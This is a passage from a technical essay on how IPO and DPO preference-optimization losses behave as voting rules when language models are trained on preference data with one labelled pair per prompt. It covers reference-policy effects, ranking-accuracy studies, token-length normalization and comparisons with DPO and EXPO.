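The paper tested this version on 500 questions, each with four statements that five people had ranked. The linear scores alone reversed 0.44% of unanimous preferences, compared with 2.24% for Bradley–Terry. Across all the unanimous and majority preferences in the program, the linear scores reversed 1.39% and Bradley–Terry reversed 17.51%. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the program directly penalizes the errors that the test counts, on the same comparisons. The test didn't include a squared loss or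 measure errors on new questions.

Hard constraints also bring back some of the problem IPO was meant to solve, because the program treats a preference as unanimous whenever a small sample of raters happens to agree. The damage is smaller than under DPO, since the constraint requires only a fixed margin. But a constraint based on five labels overrides any amount of contrary evidence from other pairs, whereas in IPO's regression those five labels would be one observation among many.

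## One labelled pair per prompt: what carries over to language-model training

The examples so far had many labels on a few responses, but most preference datasets have thousands of prompts with one comparison each. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines preference data as a list of prompts, each with one preferred and one dispreferred response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training program that also offers IPO, requires the same format. With one label, the comparison graph for a prompt is a single edge, and the observed preference probability is 0 or 1. Any averaging over people or opponents therefore has to happen across prompts, through the shared model weights.

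### Where the labels come from

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* describes several common datasets.

| Dataset | Responses | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful set) | Two per prompt, from three kinds of model | Crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Pairs of Reddit comments | The later comment wins if it has more upvotes |
| UltraFeedback | Four per prompt, from different models | GPT-4 |
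| AlpacaFarm validation set | Two per prompt | Four human raters |

According to the same paper, the vast majority of datasets in 2024 either had a single rater per pair or released only an aggregate verdict. These two kinds of label look identical in a data file, but with unlimited data and independent sampling, IPO would recover Borda scores from single-rater labels and a weighted form of Copeland's rule from majority verdicts.

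Reducing several responses to one pair also loses information. Suppose a judge ranks four responses consistently, and IPO sees all six pairs equally often. Adjacent responses in the ranking end up 0.25/τ apart, and the best and worst 0.75/τ apart. If training keeps only one pair, the target gap is 0.5/τ whether that pair contains the best and second-best responses or the best and worst.

### Averaging across prompts

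A tabular model, which has a separate score for every response to every prompt, can meet all its targets exactly. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, 60% of people prefer the first response on each, and one rater labels each pair. The gap is then +1/(2τ) on about 600 prompts and −1/(2τ) on about 400. The average gap is 0.1/τ, which is what IPO would fit on every prompt with unlimited raters, but no prompt has this gap. On the roughly 400 prompts where the rater was in the minority, the model scores the minority's choice higher, by the same margin as it scores the majority's choice higher on the rest.

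Shared weights can change this. In the simplest case, every response has one of a few styles, and the model learns one score per style. Grouping the labels by style then recovers the tabular regression, with styles in place of responses. Suppose the five voters from the majority example rank three styles a, b and c. If each prompt has two styles drawn independently and uniformly, and one random voter chooses between them, IPO ranks b first although most voters prefer a. With many prompts, one label per prompt is enough to produce this Borda result.

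This version assumes that people's preferences between styles are the same on every prompt. If 90% prefer the longer answer on half the prompts and 20% do on the other half, a model that can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt fits the average, 55%.

Independent sampling on each prompt doesn't guarantee Borda scores for styles either. Suppose everyone ranks four styles a, b, c, d from best to worst, and there are four kinds of prompt. For each prompt, the model draws two responses independently, choosing between only two styles with equal probability. The two styles depend on the kind of prompt: a and d, b and c, c and d, or a and b. Together, the prompts form the four-response comparison graph on which IPO reversed a unanimous preference. If the first three kinds are equally common and the last makes up less than 10% of prompts, IPO scores b above a, even though everyone prefers a.

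While a real language model's weights stay close to their starting values, each gap is approximately a linear function of the change in the weights, so training is roughly the linear regression with shared features, but with a very large number of features. The model can probably fit most labels individually if training lasts long enough, whereas a short run mainly fits patterns that many prompts share. The length of training therefore affects which labels IPO averages together.

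Explicit constraints matter too. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu and colleagues added the same weight-decay penalty to DPO and RLHF in a problem with three responses. The two methods agreed without the penalty and differed more as it grew. Hu and colleagues expect that constraints may have a similar effect on losses in the IPO family.

### Results that apply directly

| Earlier result | With one label per prompt |
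|---|---|
| Every label has the finite target 1/(2τ) | Applies directly |
| A unanimous winner gets the higher implicit score | Applies directly in a tabular model, but the vote has one voter |
| The gap for a pair is (P − ½)/τ | Holds on average over random labels, not for each prompt |
| Scores are weighted Borda scores | Holds for an idealized population with known preference probabilities |
| Unanimous preferences in the population determine the order | Holds for the same idealized population if voters rank consistently |

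Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the loss averaged over all possible labels, whereas researchers in practice observe only noisy binary labels. On average, a random label gives the right gradient for that loss, so the solution that minimizes it is a reasonable guide to the direction of training. But one label per prompt doesn't determine that solution, and two models that fit the same labels perfectly can rank the other responses differently.

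### When the reference policy overrides a preference

Even a model that fits its label perfectly may give the rejected response more probability. At zero loss,

log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) = log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)) + 1/(2τ).

The rejected response therefore remains more likely whenever the reference log-ratio in its favor exceeds 1/(2τ), as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves. At τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about 148. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the rejected response is still 6.7 times as likely after training. The loss on this pair is then zero, so further training on it doesn't help. At τ = 0.05, the factor is about 22,000, and the chosen response becomes 22 times as likely as the rejected one.

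For less extreme reference policies, the proposition gives a loss below which the order must be correct. If the rejected response starts out 10 times as likely as the preferred one and τ = 0.1, the loss starts at 25, and the order must be correct once the loss falls below about 7.3.

Ratios far above 1,000 are common for whole responses, because a response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, the word fragments the model produces. At an average of −1 per token, a 150-token response has a log-probability of −150 and a 100-token response has −100. If the rater chose the longer one, a target of 5 reduces the difference only from 50 to 45.

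The paper suggests using a larger margin, or setting each pair's margin based on its reference log-ratio. A margin that exactly cancels the reference log-ratio would make IPO behave as if the reference policy were uniform. But this would remove the protection the KL penalty is supposed to provide, and a single rater's choice seems weak grounds for overturning a difference of 50.

### The ranking-accuracy experiments

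The same paper measured how often models give the chosen response the higher total probability, which it calls ranking accuracy. Most of the preference-trained models it tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored below 60% on common datasets, where random guessing would give 50%. On the AlpacaFarm pairs without ties, DPO training raised the accuracy of Tulu 2 7B only from 41.9% to 42.1%, and that of Zephyr 7B from 41.5% to 42.1%. Raters often choose the longer response, and longer responses tend to have lower total probability, which helps explain scores below chance. When log-probabilities were averaged over tokens, both trained models scored about 54%.

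The paper also used the votes of AlpacaFarm's four raters to calculate what exact DPO solutions would achieve. For Zephyr, the result was 90% to 100%, depending on the regularization. IPO's ceiling would be lower at the same coefficient. If three of four raters agree and the coefficient is 0.1, exact DPO multiplies the odds by about 59,000 and exact IPO by 12. The fairer comparison makes DPO's coefficient four times as large, which reduces its factor to 16.

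The paper reports training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO. In the Pythia run it describes in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because the gap widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

None of these training runs used IPO, so the paper's only evidence about IPO is the proposition. Ranking accuracy is also a doubtful measure of the responses users will see. A model is extremely unlikely to reproduce either of two particular long responses word for word, and their relative probability may be a poor guide to the responses it produces. In the paper's tests, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

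Later work has found related problems with DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that DPO doesn't adequately raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones. It proposes mixing the reference model into the term for the rejected response. Hugging Face notes that DPO usually widens the gap between the two responses by making the rejected one less likely rather than the chosen one more likely.

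The "accuracy" that Hugging Face's program reports during training instead measures how often the chosen response has a higher implicit score than the rejected one. The voting results are about the order of these scores. This accuracy can reach 100% even if the model still gives every rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

The theory uses a response's total log-probability, but some implementations of IPO use the per-token average. *TRL documentation* for TPO, a related training method, specifies length-normalized log-probabilities for the IPO option and sums for the default logistic loss. PyTorch's version of the loss, based on Hugging Face's code, takes log-probabilities as inputs, so it can receive either sums or averages. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu and colleagues remark that researchers commonly apply length normalization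 to DPO-like methods without saying so.

With averaging, the quantity that IPO fits is

s(chosen)/L(chosen) − s(rejected)/L(rejected),

where s is the implicit score and L is the number of tokens. The target is still 1/(2τ), but it now applies per token. For two 100-token responses at τ = 0.1, the gap in total implicit scores must reach 500 instead of 5. To regularize as strongly as the summed version, τ would have to be 100 times as large.

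When responses have different lengths, averaging can also undo the unanimity guarantee. Suppose every voter ranks response x above y and y above z, and the responses are 10, 30 and 10 tokens long. With uniform sampling, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, ordinary IPO makes y about 1.4 times as likely as z. With averaging, the per-token scores follow the Borda scores, at about 0.11 for x, −0.22 for y and −0.56 for z. Multiplying by length gives total scores of about 1.1, −6.7 and −5.6, so z becomes about three times as likely as y. Both y and z are very rare, but the model still samples z more often than y even though every voter prefers y.

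The argument for averaging is that total log-probabilities depend heavily on length, which is why Hugging Face offers a length-normalized DPO loss. But a model generates text from its ordinary probabilities, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that it is unclear how to sample from the normalized ones.

Names for the coefficient also cause confusion. Hugging Face's 2024 *TRL documentation* describes IPO's beta as the reciprocal of the gap. In Azar and colleagues' loss, the target gap is half the reciprocal of the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.1 gives a target of 5, not 10.

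### Comparisons with DPO

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small bandit problems, so evidence about language models must come from later work. Hu and colleagues started from a Llama 3 model already fine-tuned on conversations and found that DPO scored higher than IPO on AlpacaEval 2, with or without the correction for answer length.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
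| Before preference training | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| EXPO, regression version | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO is Hu and colleagues' own method. Its regression version also uses a squared loss, but it fits a probability instead of a log-ratio. The target is a weighted average of the label and the preference probability implied by the reference policy. IPO's lower score is therefore not evidence against squared losses in general.

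DPO's uncorrected win rate is 3.5 percentage points higher than IPO's, which is roughly two standard errors if the 805 questions are independent and variation between training runs is ignored. The coefficients, 0.05 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, were the best values from an earlier study, but Hu and colleagues used a different batch size. An IPO coefficient of 0.5 sets a target of 1. With summed log-probabilities, this multiplies the odds of the chosen response by at most 2.7 on a single pair. Averaging allows a factor of 2.7 for every token, so the strength of regularization depends greatly on whether the implementation sums or averages log-probabilities.

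Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on IMDb film reviews, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both versions of EXPO beat DPO and IPO. Hu and colleagues used the same coefficient, 0.1, for DPO and IPO, which doesn't regularize the two losses equally.

The choice of loss may matter less for other purposes, such as estimating how much each data source contributes to training. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) tested a method for this, using IPO in its main experiments. Repeating them with DPO on two small models, with 135 million and 500 million parameters, gave the same qualitative pattern. The experiments weren't designed to show which loss trains the better model.

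None of these comparisons tests IPO as a voting rule. AlpacaEval measures wins against one fixed opponent, as judged by one AI, whereas IPO's objective is the average win rate against μ, as judged by the raters. The HelpSteer simulations by Chen and colleagues involved no language model. The five-voter experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues comes closer because it trained a language model, but it did not include IPO.

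### Data that could test the voting results

A direct test needs several responses per prompt and many raters for every pair. AlpacaFarm's four raters are enough to check whether IPO's gap grows with the vote margin, but one pair can't distinguish Borda scores from majority rule. UltraFeedback has enough responses for a Borda ranking, but GPT-4's labels don't show how people disagree.

With both kinds of data, researchers could estimate P for every pair, choose μ and calculate the Borda scores before training. They could then train IPO on individual labels and compare the fitted gaps with (B(i) − B(j))/τ. Prompts on which the Borda and majority orders differ would be the most informative. Comparing a model trained on one random label per prompt with one trained on all the labels would show how much averaging the shared weights provide. Testing on held-out prompts would show whether the learned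 order generalizes.

Testing unanimity would require especially many raters. Four responses form six pairs, so 25 raters per pair means 150 labels per prompt, unless each rater ranks all four responses at once. Even if all 25 agree on a pair, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of people who disagree is about 11%, so a single reversal of such a pair could be consistent with a population that isn't unanimous. A convincing test would need many such pairs or far more raters on a few of them.
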